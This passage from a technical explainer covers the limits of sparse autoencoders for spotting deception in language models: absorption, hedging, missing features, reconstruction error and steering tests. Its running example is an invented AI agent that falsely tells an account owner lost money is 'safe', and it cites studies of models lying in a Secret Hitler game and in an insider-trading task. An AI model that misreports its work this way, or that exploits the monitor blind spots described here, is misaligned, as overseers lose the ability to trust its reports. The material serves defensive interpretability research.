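4. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect clearly exceeds the runner-up's.

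The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words that the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern by layer. First-letter features in sparser SAEs tended to be right when active but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often when active.

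The true rates are probably higher because the method misses cases where several features share the absorbed content, or where the general feature is weakly active instead of silent. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, broadens the measure to include both cases. The original method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to a later token, so ablating features at the word itself has little effect.

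Measuring a similar rate for deception would require an equally reliable list of deceptive passages, which is much harder to make than a list of words starting with S.

### Why sparsity causes absorption

Suppose a general concept has direction $p$ and a specific one has direction $c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The general concept is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, always alongside the general one. For example, $p$ could represent deception and $c$ lying about money, although 25% is a high rate for deception.

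One possible dictionary has a separate feature for each concept. Another replaces the specific feature with a merged one that points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. As in the giraffe example in the previous section, the merged feature alone can rebuild a token with both concepts, at a strength of 1.41 instead of a total of 2:

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

| | Separate features | With a merged feature |
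|---|---|---|
| Token with $p$ only (20% of tokens) | general 1 | general 1 |
| Token with $p$ and $c$ (5% of tokens) | general 1, specific 1 | general 0, merged 1.41 |
| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average total strength | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every token exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't favour either one. During training, the sparsity constraint favours the second dictionary, in which the general feature is silent whenever the specific concept is present. This is true whether the SAE penalises total activation strength or limits the number of active features.

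The encoder can easily produce this. If the general feature's encoder direction is $p - c$, a token with only $p$ gives a reading of 1 and a token with both $p$ and $c$ gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the feature in effect detects deception except about money.

In the giraffe example, the general feature disappeared from the dictionary. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still activates on most of its cases and its top examples look fine.

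Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature drops to half strength on tokens with both concepts, and the other feature makes up the difference, the total strength is about 1.62. The penalty falls steadily as the total drops from 2 towards 1.41, and Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for any degree of absorption. In one of their toy models, where the general concept varied in strength, the general feature's activation was 0.22 instead of 1 on a token with both concepts at full strength. It fell to zero when the general concept weakened to 0.75.

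The general feature can weaken even if the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When 5% of the specific concept's appearances were on its own, the general feature still dropped to 0.67 on tokens with both concepts. A feature weakened this way may still be active but rank too low to appear in a list of the top ten.

### Correlated concepts in a narrow dictionary

Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts in the data, a feature for one concept tends to include some of another concept that is correlated with it. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

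If an SAE has room for only one feature on the same tokens as before, and that feature points exactly along $p$, it misses $c$ on 5% of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.050. If the feature tilts to include about a quarter as much of $c$ as of $p$, it does slightly worse on tokens with $p$ alone but better on tokens with both, and the error falls to 0.038. A one-feature SAE trained on such data learned roughly this mixture, while one trained on data where the two concepts were independent learned $p$ alone.

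If two concepts rarely appear together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other, which can keep it silent when both are present. Suppose that deception rarely appears in formal business prose in the training text. A "deception" feature might then include minus a quarter of the "formal business prose" direction. Its reading would be about 25% lower for a formal lie than for a casual one, which may put it below its threshold. The feature could then miss a lie in a formal message to an account owner.

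Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs, continuing training, and checking how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

### Losing a place when the wording changes

In a TopK SAE, a feature can also go silent because $k$ other features activate more strongly. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens when a text is paraphrased. The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. They averaged each text's activations into one vector and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase.

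The share of rare features (those active on 0.5–5% of the sample) that stayed active fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Common features were much more stable, at 96% or above in the settings reported for them. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing SAEs by the usual quality measures would have favoured those with the least dependable rare features.

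Features drop out of the top $k$ more often when $k$ is larger because activations near the cut-off are closer together. The gap between the last feature selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 on about 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and on 54% at $k = 128$. One rare feature ranked 128th was 0.022 above the cut-off, and a paraphrase with the same content moved it to 155th. Of the active features nearest the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

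A feature near the top of a readout is therefore fairly likely to stay there when the wording changes, while a weak one may drop out. In the invented message about the money, "secrecy" had a strength of 4 and 54 other features had a strength of 3, so a small shift in strength could have removed "secrecy" from the readout. A feature that tracks a particular phrase should also go silent when that phrase changes, so some dropouts are legitimate.

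Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the SAE to rank a text's active features above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On new texts, this training raised the share of rare features that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2. It helped slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the share was already 93%, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

### Concepts without a feature

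The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. For the most part, SAEs trained on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data recovered only the most common directions, and Chanin and colleagues note that even very wide SAEs for language models seem to lack some features. Most SAE training text probably contains few examples of an AI assistant misleading its user, and Templeton and colleagues' training text contained no human–assistant dialogue. A search for "deception" in such a dictionary may return features for betrayal in novels and fraud in the news, but none for an assistant misleading its user. The concept may still affect the activation, and its effect would then appear in other features or in the reconstruction error.

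### Measured sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to find out how common insensitive features are without using labels. They gave a language model 15 short snippets that activated a feature, asked it to write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The new snippets seem to have been fair tests. Human judges who didn't know which were which rated 79% of the snippets that didn't activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

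Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven types of SAE compared. Label scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24).

These averages are reassuring for ordinary features, but a "deception" feature would probably do worse. Tian and colleagues left out features that appeared fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that needed more than about ten tokens of context on either side. In the largest dictionaries, these two filters removed 79% of the features. Whether a sentence is a lie usually depends on something much more than ten tokens away.

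The test also measures how often the feature activates on new text similar to its known examples, and those examples may cover only part of what the label suggests. If a "deception" feature's examples all come from novels about betrayal, the language model will write more scenes of betrayal for the test. The feature could score 100% and still fail to activate on a polite, false progress report.

### Deception features during lies

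DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model read an invented transcript of five rounds in which it was the secret leader of the Fascist side. Other players then asked which side it was on, and it would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

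For Gemma 2, the researchers searched a public dictionary's feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching features fired when the model lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were silent in most deceptive examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

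This warning is useful but preliminary. The team had no paid computing, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and didn't report how often each feature fired. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the result concerns lying that the instructions invited. Two of the silent features were for political speech and news, and there is no strong reason to expect those to fire in a party game. The "secrecy" feature might have fired because the whole game is about secret roles. Running the same transcript with a player who has nothing to hide would help settle this.

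The silence also doesn't show that the dictionary lost the information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes trained on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes trained on its SAE features. On most datasets, the SAE probes did about as well or slightly worse. But a probe can combine thousands of features, far more than the few whose labels a person reads.

Choosing features by their behaviour instead of their labels may work better. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) took the two features at each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. Some were strongly active under one instruction and almost silent under the other. But the instructions themselves differ, so such a feature might respond to being told to lie rather than to lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues had a similar problem in a second experiment, on insider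 trading. Features analysed without their labels separated responses that made the trade from refusals, but those that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may well have been detecting trades.

### What Matryoshka SAEs fix

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE. Its dictionary is divided into nested levels. During training, each level must reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss is the sum of the errors at every level.

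The earlier example shows why this helps. Suppose the innermost level contains only the general feature. On a token with both concepts, the squared error at that level is 1 if the general feature is active, because only $c$ is missing, and 2 if it's silent. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error on each of these tokens, while reducing the sparsity penalty by only about 0.06 at the earlier rate of 0.1 per unit of strength, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

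Bussmann and colleagues confirmed in a toy model that the general features stayed active alongside the specific ones. They also show the problem in a small model trained on children's stories, where a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises tests on Gemma-2-2B in which Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other designs. Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries now use Matryoshka training, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

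Matryoshka SAEs lose a little reconstruction accuracy, but hedging is probably the more serious drawback. Their inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs, so the general features in them pick up pieces of the specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner levels less weight reduces this problem, because hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder while absorption subtracts it, so the two can offset each other. In a toy model, the two effects nearly cancelled at a weight of 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level at about 0.75 of the next larger one did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, though not all. They don't expect any single weighting to suit every feature.

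Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, so a feature's silence is less likely to come from absorption. The silence still needs checking, because Matryoshka training doesn't add concepts the dictionary lacks, and Matryoshka SAEs were among the seven types whose sensitivity fell as the dictionary grew.

### Testing the feature on known cases

A silent feature becomes informative once we know how often it fires when the concept is definitely present. By Bayes' rule:

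$$\frac{P(\text{deception} \mid \text{silent})}{P(\text{honesty} \mid \text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{deception})}{P(\text{honesty})} \times \frac{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{deception})}{P(\text{silent} \mid \text{honesty})}$$

Suppose that before looking at the features, we give a report a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that the feature fires on 5% of honest reports.

| Share of known deceptive reports on which the feature fires | Chance of deception if it is silent |
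|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The feature's silence provides almost no evidence in the first row but strong evidence in the last. The readout looks the same in both cases, so a report of silence is hard to interpret unless it also gives the feature's sensitivity.

The known cases should resemble the case in question. For the agent that lost the money, a researcher could set up many accounts in which the same model makes a loss, then keep the runs where it reports that the money is safe just after reading the true balance. Runs where the model correctly reports the loss make a good comparison because they also involve missing money. The layer, tokens and threshold for "active" should match those in the original reading. Paraphrasing the reports would show whether the feature depends on their wording.

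If the feature misses many of the known cases, the next step is to find features that do fire on them. A researcher can select these features using half of the cases and measure their sensitivity on the other half. Several features together may miss fewer cases than any one of them, but this also needs to be measured because it depends on how much their misses overlap. Two features that each miss 40% of cases are both silent on 16% if their misses are independent, but on 40% if they always miss the same cases.

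The number of known cases tested limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If the feature fires on all of 20 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fires on all of 100, the limit is 3%.

A finding from such a test might read, "The 'false statements' feature was active in 57 of 60 known false reports and 3 of 60 honest ones, but not in this one." This is much more useful than "no deception features were active", but it applies only to the kind of deception tested. Researchers usually have to provoke their known cases with a prompt or an artificial task, and a feature that is active for those lies may be inactive for lies the model tells unprompted.

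## Measuring what the dictionary leaves out

When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, part of what the concept adds to an activation $x$ may end up in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation. A readout describes only $\hat{x}$, but the model's later layers use $x$, so a readout can be right about every feature and still omit something that affected the output.

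### How long the error is

An SAE that explains 90% of the variance sounds nearly complete, but variance is a squared quantity. If the FVU is 0.1, the typical length of the error relative to the centred activation (the activation minus its average) is

$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|}{\|x-\bar{x}\|} \approx \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

An error 32% as long as the centred activation can exceed the contribution of a listed feature. In the invented message to the account owner, the rebuilt activation at "safe" had a squared length of 1,657. If this is 90% of the centred activation's squared length, and the error is perpendicular to the rebuilt part, the total is 1,841 and the error has a squared length of 184, or a length of 13.6. Only the two strongest features, "position in text" (20) and "content words" (16), contribute more than that. "False statements" contributes 6, so the error could contain five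 more features of the same strength.

If the dictionary explained 65% of the variance, the minimum that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, the error would have a length of 30, 50% longer than the strongest feature. This limits how much could be missing but doesn't show what is missing. The error could contain one strong concept or hundreds that are too faint to list anyway.

FVU is also an average over many tokens, and some tokens are much harder to reconstruct than others. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a small SAE's error on each token predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well. So if one dictionary does badly on a passage, a larger one will probably also do worse there than elsewhere.

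### Variance and predictions

FVU treats every direction in activation space alike, whether or not the model uses it. The other common measure is how much the model's loss rises when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

The average loss can stay the same while the predictions change. If a model gives 40% to the right word and 40% to "bank" before the substitution, and 40% to the right word and 40% to "river" after it, its loss on that token is unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would be above zero, because it compares the two full sets of probabilities.

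A direction's variance can be a poor measure of its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the highest variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features on that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which held 6–7% of the variance. The researchers asked a model to name a member of a category and swapped one part of a concept's vector for the same part of another's. Swapping the small part put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the large part did so in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found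 no replication. But it gives a good reason not to assume that the 10% of variance a dictionary might leave unexplained is the least important part.

### Why "loss recovered" is usually close to 100%

Many papers convert the rise in loss to a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is very large and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

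In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed measuring loss on a different scale, by the training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss. When they substituted reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but they would expect the same loss from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both numbers can be right because the last small reductions in loss are very expensive. Suppose that a model's loss is 2.0, that zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0, and that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute. The equivalent share of compute is then $(2.0/L_{\text{SAE}})^{20}$:

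| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 38% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 1.2% |

On these assumptions, the four-point gap between an SAE that recovers 95% of the loss and one that recovers 99% corresponds to about a thirtyfold difference in compute.

Loss recovered also depends on the baseline. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of with zeros, which raises the loss less. If that raised the loss to 7.0 in this example, the SAE in the third row would score 96% instead of 98%. A percentage reported without its baseline therefore can't be compared with other results.

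Compute equivalents require a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model's family, which outsiders often don't have. A model with an SAE inserted may also fail at quite different things from a less-trained model. A large model might lose much of its internal structure while still predicting common words well, in which case even the compute equivalent would overstate how much the dictionary captures. A low figure means the dictionary's features shouldn't be treated as a complete account of the activation, though a dictionary that misses a lot could still have an excellent feature for false statements.

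### Figures for recent dictionaries

Variance figures are easier to find than compute equivalents. *REINS SAE*, a 2026 release for two small Qwen3.5 models, reports a normalised squared error, averaged over layers, of 9.5% for one model and 11.0% for the other, with about 128 active features per token. If the normaliser is the variance, these are fractions of variance unexplained (FVUs), and the error vectors have about 31% and 33% of the centred activation's length. Some layers will be worse than these averages.

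A single dominant direction can inflate such totals. Outside that direction, the standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12–33% of the variance unexplained at 64 active features, so the errors were 35–57% as long as the rest of the activation. Training the SAE without the dominant direction reduced the rise in the model's loss by up to 44%.

Larger dictionaries help, but apparently only up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

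$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. This gives 31% unexplained for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, with a floor of 18.6% however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues also needed a floor to fit their results for GPT-4, and their formula puts it at about 19% for 64 active features. The closeness of the two numbers may be a coincidence, since the models, layers and SAEs differ. Both floors are extrapolations from the sizes that the researchers tested, so they don't prove that a better method couldn't go lower.

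### What the error contains

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggested that some of it might be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress well. When they trained SAEs on pure random noise, doubling the number of features reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2's activations. Noise mixed into the activations would therefore keep the error from falling much below a certain level as features are added.

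Engels and colleagues ran about 247,000 activations per model through hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the reconstruction error from the original activation. On held-out activations, the regression explained 15–72% of the error's variance, averaged over its coordinates. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

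If the error were random noise added by the SAE, neither prediction would work. It seems more likely that SAEs mostly fail to learn some whole regions of activation space than that they only shrink the activation. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short. But if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the error would be a fraction of the activation, and the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

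The regression splits the error into a linear part, which it can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed about the same size for a given number of active features. In other layers, the remainder also shrank somewhat, but there were fewer SAEs to compare.

The linear part probably contains features the dictionary hasn't learned. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the remainder unexplained, and labels for the features from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher. These differences are modest, so the split doesn't cleanly separate missing concepts from junk. Adding either part back to the reconstruction also reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so leaving out the remainder hurts the model's predictions too.

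A better encoder didn't help much. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but used a slower search to choose the active features for each token, which reduced the total error by 3–5% and left the remainder almost unchanged.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that the linearly predictable part of SAE error contains learnable features. SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller error on that kind of text than Gemma Scope's general SAEs did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. An SAE trained on AI agents' transcripts might do better on such transcripts for the same reason.

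#### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This looked like a serious flaw, as if SAEs tended to discard exactly the information the model's predictions depended on.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed the result but showed that random changes were too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a completely random direction consists mostly of directions in which they hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations. This generally affected the predictions about as much as the SAE's error did. The effects were almost identical at layer 6 but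 matched less closely at some other layers.

SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. That is less alarming than the original finding, but it still means the error usually contains things the model uses.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some of the error may come from concepts that don't fit on a single direction, such as weekdays and months, which lie on circles. Shi and colleagues describe tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in which swapping only the part of a layer's activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of swapping the whole activation. Similar circles in GPT-2 are harder to interpret because the model answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

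Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE's dictionary has eight features spaced 45 degrees apart. A time halfway between two features is 22.5 degrees from each. If the SAE uses only one of them, the error has length $\sin 22.5° \approx 0.38$, so the squared error is about 15% of the vector's squared length. With 16 evenly spaced features, the largest squared error falls to about 4%. Using two neighbouring features would remove the error, but would take up two of the limited number of active features.

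So a large enough dictionary can rebuild the circle quite well, and curved concepts alone don't explain why some error remains however large the dictionary gets. But the readout is still misleading, because it might list "early morning" and "around noon" as separate features without showing that they are positions on the same circle. Shi and colleagues report that, in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE, features each covered a small stretch of a curved shape. The reader would have to examine the features as a group to recover the concept.

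### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, show the error that an ordinary readout omits. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's output. Its features come from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what a layer's small neural network computes instead of rebuilding an activation. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce at a given layer and token appears in the graph as an unlabeled error node, with arrows to the features and outputs it influences.

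Anthropic's method adds these errors back and keeps the model's attention patterns fixed, so the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The method guarantees this match, so it would hold even if the features explained almost nothing.

The replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that travels only through features, is a better guide. Shi and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of two designs on an 18-layer model, each with 10 million features. The older design, which has a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.37. The newer one, in which a feature can write to several layers, scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence still passed through at least one error node.

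The improvement came mostly from shorter paths. Features supplied about 78% of the incoming influence at each step in the older design and 80% in the newer one, but the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so there were fewer steps at which error could enter. Even a small gap at each step compounds over a long path. A rough calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the older design and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the newer one, close to the reported scores.

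Researchers can measure the size of an arrow from an error node, but they don't know what the error node represents. Suppose a graph for the invented message shows "secrecy" influencing "Don't worry", but most of the input to "secrecy" comes from error nodes. The graph is then evidence that the feature affected the reply, but it can't show whether the missing money or something else in the prompt activated the feature. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

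#### A grammar circuit that depends on its errors

An AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, studied what error nodes do in a simpler case. Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The team scored each intervention from 0 to 1 by how much of the model's normal preference for the right verb remained.

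Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the normal values of about 25 features in layers 18 and 19, with the errors still replaced, raised it to about 0.8. This suggests that errors in the earlier layers contained information the model needed to compute those later features. If so, a readout from one of the earlier layers could omit the plural subject even though the model was already using it.

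Inserting the errors from a matching sentence with a singular subject pushed the model towards the singular verb, so the errors seem to contain something specific to the sentence. The effect of removing them therefore probably doesn't come only from unnatural activations that the later layers couldn't handle. The team calls its results preliminary, and they concern one grammatical task in a small model.

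### What to report with a readout

Two measurements on the passage itself would tell a reader much more than the dictionary's average scores. The first is the size of the error on the tokens in the readout:

$$\frac{\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $t$ is the token. If one direction dominates the variance, both lengths should exclude it. The result is most useful when compared with the usual value for similar text. An error of 33% at the token "safe", when 15% is normal for messages to account owners, would suggest that this message contains something the dictionary doesn't represent well.

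The second measurement is whether the behaviour persists when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. For the invented message, a researcher could make the substitution on every token up to "the money is" and check how often the model still continues with "safe". Sampling many continuations helps, because one changed word could be chance.

If the behaviour persists, the dictionary's features are enough to produce it, though the few in the readout may not be. Repeating the test with every other feature set to its average would show how much the readout omits. The result also depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Such an SAE should pass this test more easily, but Lee and Heimersheim point out that training for the output alone may change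 how the model computes it.

If the behaviour disappears, the error may have contained something essential, or the substitution may have disrupted the model. Lee and Heimersheim's comparison can help the researcher tell which. It moves the original activations by the same distances as the SAE's errors, but along differences between other real activations. Suppose the model writes "safe" in 48 of 50 normal runs, 45 of 50 runs with these changes, and 9 of 50 runs with the rebuilt activations. The size of the change can't explain that drop, so something in the error was probably helping to produce the false report. The researcher could then restore the error one token at a time to find where it matters, but the readout would have no label for what the error contains.

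## Testing whether a feature affects behaviour

Replacing the whole activation with its rebuilt version tests the dictionary as a whole, not any single feature. To find out whether the "secrecy" feature contributed to the false message about the money, a researcher has to change that feature, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model still writes that the money is safe.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

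Let $f_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $m$ a number computed from the model's output, such as its preference in log-odds for one next word over another. Ablation removes the feature's contribution to the activation $x$:

$$\text{ablation effect} = m(x) - m(x - f_i d_i)$$

Steering adds an amount $\alpha$ of the direction, or subtracts it if $\alpha$ is negative, whether or not the feature was active. A variant called clamping fixes the feature at a chosen strength $c$:

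$$x' = x + \alpha d_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Ablating a feature means clamping it at zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a feature by editing its strength in the SAE's list, decoding the edited list and adding the reconstruction error back, which gives the same result. If researchers leave the error out, as some do, the edited run also lacks everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so they should compare it with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction, not with a normal run.

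Gradient attribution estimates the ablation effect from the slope of $m$:

$$m(x) - m(x - f_i d_i) \approx f_i\,(\nabla m \cdot d_i)$$

As with the rankings earlier, the estimate is cheap but can be far off for large changes.

Ablation, steering and attribution mainly provide evidence about whether the model uses the concept in producing its output. Ablation is the most direct test because it removes the feature's contribution on the passage being studied. Steering shows what effects a direction can have, but the direction may not have had those effects on that passage. Attribution only suggests which features to test. An intervention can also support the weaker claim that the model represents the concept, if the effect matches the feature's label across many kinds of text. Showing that the activation contains the direction doesn't require an intervention, and none of the three methods can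 establish that the model has a belief or an intention.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. Adding the feature to runs that lack it tests whether it is sufficient, given everything else in those runs. Either test can mislead on its own. Ablating "formal prose" might wreck the whole message to the account owner, including the false statement, even though adding "formal prose" to an honest message wouldn't make it false. Adding "secrecy" might make the model lie even if other features cause its ordinary lies.

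*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) applies both tests to whole dictionaries. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model does this using the name that appears once, the repeated name, and their order. This let Makelov and colleagues build a dictionary by hand to compare SAEs against. The dictionary's vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences.

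Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right name, which averaged about 3.3 in log-odds. The sufficiency score is the share of this preference that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For necessity, they replaced the activation with the overall average plus the reconstruction error, so that only what the dictionary missed still varied between sentences:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{average + error}} - m_{\text{average}}|}{|m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{average}}|}$$

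Suppose the preference is 3.0 with the reconstruction, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the average plus the error. Sufficiency is 3.0/3.3 = 0.91 and necessity is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.80. The dictionary nearly suffices, but its error still contains some information about the answer.

Some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could edit the names about as well as the hand-built dictionary. This is encouraging, but the model was small and the facts relevant to the task were already known. Nobody has a list of the relevant facts for false progress reports. A "deception" feature can still be compared with a simpler baseline, the average activation on false reports minus the average on honest ones. If steering with that difference changes the model's honesty much more than steering with the feature does, the feature captures at most part of what affects the model's honesty.

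### Features that detect without producing

A feature can track a concept in the text without making the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how likely the model becomes to write one of the 20 when they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

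In the two Gemma 2 models studied, features rarely scored high as both input and output features. The first half of the layers had mostly input features, and the last third had mostly output features. Strongly amplifying a layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for "hair" by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

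Features in the middle layers, where many readouts come from, scored low on both measures. They may still affect behaviour, because the output score only counts particular words. For example, a feature that made a model hide its losses might not promote any fixed set of words.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports an example less tied to specific words. One SAE feature was fairly good at separating things a model knew about from things it didn't, scoring 0.81 where guessing gives 0.5. But steering that feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Amplifying a feature can even suppress the behaviour its label describes, as happened with one feature in Claude Mythos Preview.

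### How well labelled features steer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with simpler methods on a large scale. They used 500 Gemma Scope feature labels for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. The model responded to ordinary instructions while a steering method pushed its answer towards the labelled concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

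Prompting, which simply means asking for the concept, did best. SAEs also did worse than the difference between average activations, both for steering and for detecting concepts. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the larger model and kept only features with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
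| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
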